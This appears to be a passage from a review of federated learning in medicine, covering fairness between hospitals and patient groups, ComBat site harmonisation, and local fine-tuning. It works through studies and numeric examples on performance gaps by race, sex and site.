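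*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* (Ren, Park and colleagues, 2025), one of two studies that also examined patient groups, used 108,486 operations at two Florida hospitals. Jacksonville supplied 26% of the training operations but treated 49% of the African American patients in the training data. The federated model's AUROC was similar to the pooled model's for eight of nine complications. For the ninth, a long stay in intensive care, the federated model was slightly better in Gainesville but worse in Jacksonville (0.87 compared with 0.89 for predictions made before surgery). In Jacksonville, it also had a lower area under the precision-recall curve than the pooled model for most complications. Within each hospital, results by sex, race and age followed similar patterns in both models.

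Saciuk, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, divided the records of 7,272 Israeli patients into two regions. Each region sent the sums that logistic regression needs to update its coefficients, rather than a finished model to be averaged. Adding these sums gives nearly the same result as merging the records, and the coefficients differed by less than 0.01 on average. The federated and pooled models also showed similar differences in missed cases between social groups. This kind of federated learning reproduces the pooled model, including any performance gaps it has.

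However, Saciuk and colleagues had to apply the federated model to the merged records to count missed cases, and a real network would not have merged records. Each hospital could instead count its own detected and missed cases in each patient group and send only the totals.

### Equality between hospitals and equality between patient groups

"Fairness" in federated learning can mean that a model works equally well at every hospital or for every patient group. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review of 38 studies, found that half of them addressed equality between hospitals.

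*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) is a typical example. In a simulation with four hospitals, FedProx reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between hospitals from 3.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This result does not show whether the model worked equally well for men and women.

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, worked out when the two goals coincide. They assume that patients from the same group are alike at every hospital. A hospital's error is then the average of the group errors, weighted by its mix of patients:

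error at hospital k = Σ (share of group a at hospital k) × (error in group a).

A model can have the same error at every hospital and still perform much worse for one patient group. Suppose its error is 15% for majority patients and 40% for minority patients. If every hospital has 80% majority and 20% minority patients, the error is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20% everywhere. But if one hospital treats only majority patients and another only minority patients, their errors are 15% and 40%, and improving the worse hospital means improving predictions for the minority. Papadaki and colleagues prove that minimising the error of the worst-served hospital also minimises that of the worst-served group if each group has a hospital that treats only that group, but few real networks meet this condition.

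FedMinMax gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error across the whole network. It provably reaches the same solution as the equivalent method on merged data. But a model can perform well for a group overall and still perform badly for that group at a particular hospital.

Federated training can also spread a performance gap from one participant to another. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) tested this on census data from the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, with 1,000 training records each. In one task, models predicted whether people had a high income. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income averaged 17 percentage points with local models, 20 with a pooled model and 22 with a federated one. States whose local models had small gaps tended to get a less equal model by joining, while those with large gaps tended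 to get a more equal one.

For the other census tasks, health coverage and employment, federated training instead narrowed the gaps by race and sex to about the same size as pooling did, or slightly smaller. The study is therefore evidence that joining a network can make a hospital's predictions less equal, but not that it usually will.

*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FairLoRA, a method for medical images that treats patient groups partly separately. FairLoRA starts from a large pretrained network, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds a correction, U × S × V, to some of them. U and V are large tables of numbers shared by all groups, while S is a short list of multipliers specific to each group, so the method estimates only a few numbers from each group's own patients. The server averages U, S and V across hospitals.

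The researchers tested it on 10,000 chest X-rays each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, selected so that disease was equally common in both. The table compares its results on the MIMIC-CXR images with those of PromptFL, a federated method that adjusts only the text input of the pretrained network.

| AUROC | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.817 |
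| FairLoRA | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.856 |

Performance improved for every group, and the gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.108 to 0.033. However, Li and colleagues had removed the difference in disease rates between the collections, which is one of the main reasons models learn to use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease.

Their other experiment, on detecting glaucoma, was less encouraging. It used eye images of 16,681 patients from one Boston hospital, divided into three simulated hospitals. FairLoRA had the highest overall AUROC, but at two of the three simulated hospitals it did worse for Black patients than an earlier method, FedHEAL. At one of those two, FairLoRA's AUROC was 0.727 for Black patients and 0.812 for White patients, compared with 0.796 and 0.715 for FedHEAL. The overall gain there came mainly from the largest group.

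Stronger privacy protection may conflict with equal performance. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss* studied models that outline structures on X-rays. Federated methods with a fairness objective reduced the gaps between demographic groups, but versions with added privacy protection performed worse.

### Removing each site's shift and spread

Even without a legal barrier, measurements from two hospitals may not be comparable. One scanner may make the brain's outer layer look slightly thicker than another does. ComBat, the most widely used correction, began in gene research and later spread to brain imaging, as *Replicability of Functional Brain Networks* recounts. As *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* sets out, it treats each measurement as

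y = α + βx + γ + δe.

Here α is the overall average, x contains characteristics such as age, and β contains their effects. γ is the site's typical shift, δ is its spread, and e is the remaining variation between people. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates

harmonised y = (y − α − βx − γ)/δ + α + βx.

This removes the site's shift and spread but restores the effects of the characteristics in x. ComBat also estimates γ and δ by combining information from many measurements, which makes the estimates more stable at small sites.

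The correction can erase a real difference between groups if x leaves out group membership. Suppose the true average thickness is 2.6 mm in group 1 and 2.4 mm in group 2. Site A scans only group 1, and site B scans only group 2 with a scanner that adds 0.1 mm. The measured averages are 2.6 and 2.5 mm. Harmonisation without group membership moves both to 2.55 mm, removing the real difference of 0.2 mm along with the scanner's error.

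The usual response is to include group and disease in x. *Assessing Multi-Site rs-fMRI-Based Connectomic Harmonization Using Information Theory*, for example, protected sex, age and diagnosis. This works only if the groups overlap between sites. When site and group coincide completely, it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the measured difference comes from each. In the next table, site A has 90 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2, and site B has the reverse.

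| Average thickness (mm) | Site A, group 1 | Site A, group 2 | Site B, group 1 | Site B, group 2 | Overall difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 0.12 |
| Harmonised without group | 2.57 | 2.37 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 0.07 |
| Harmonised with group | 2.65 | 2.45 | 2.65 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

Including the group recovers the true difference, but the separation depends heavily on the ten people in the smaller group at each site. Real measurements vary from person to person, so the estimate would be rough. A study that protects only sex, age and diagnosis would not protect a difference between ethnic groups.

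Protecting the diagnosis during harmonisation causes another problem when the model is meant to predict that diagnosis. If sites differ in spread, the formula needs each patient's diagnosis, which nobody knows yet for a new patient. If researchers harmonise the test patients using their recorded diagnoses, they leak the answer into the test data.

*Distributed Harmonization* proposes a way for hospitals to harmonise their data without exchanging records. Researchers usually check whether harmonisation removes site differences and preserves biological ones, so its effect on performance gaps between patient groups appears largely untested. It could plausibly help a group whose patients mostly come from a hospital with an unusual scanner, but not if the gap comes from too few patients, biased labels or features that predict less well in that group. Harmonisation may also leave clues to which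 hospital the data came from, as the study of colour-standardised tissue slides found.

### Adjusting the shared model at each hospital

A hospital can adapt the shared model to its own patients instead of making all the data alike. It can fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on local records, usually with fewer passes and smaller steps so that the model changes only a little. Recalibration is a smaller change that adjusts only the predicted risks.

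In Jackson and colleagues' HIV study, fine-tuning improved the federated models' predictions of death and tuberculosis, but did not consistently improve those of cancer. The researchers also divided Brazilian patients into increasingly different simulated sites. Federated models without fine-tuning became less accurate as the differences grew, and for cancer, purely local models were better when the sites were very different.

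Fine-tuning adapts a model to the hospital's patients as a whole, so the local majority again has the most influence. A separate adjustment for a minority can easily have too little data. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 patients, 200 of them from the minority, and 9% of that group die. The hospital has only 18 deaths to learn from when estimating how the group's risk differs from the shared model's prediction. Even the group's average risk has a 95% interval from about 6% to 14%, calculated on the log-odds scale as in the formula of Riley and colleagues. At a hospital with 500 patients and the same mix, the group would have 20 patients and perhaps two deaths.

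Hospitals can also share the adjustment itself. FairLoRA does this by averaging each group's multipliers across all hospitals, so a hospital with 20 minority patients benefits from data on minority patients treated elsewhere. But the shared adjustment will be wrong for local patients if the group's risks differ between hospitals.
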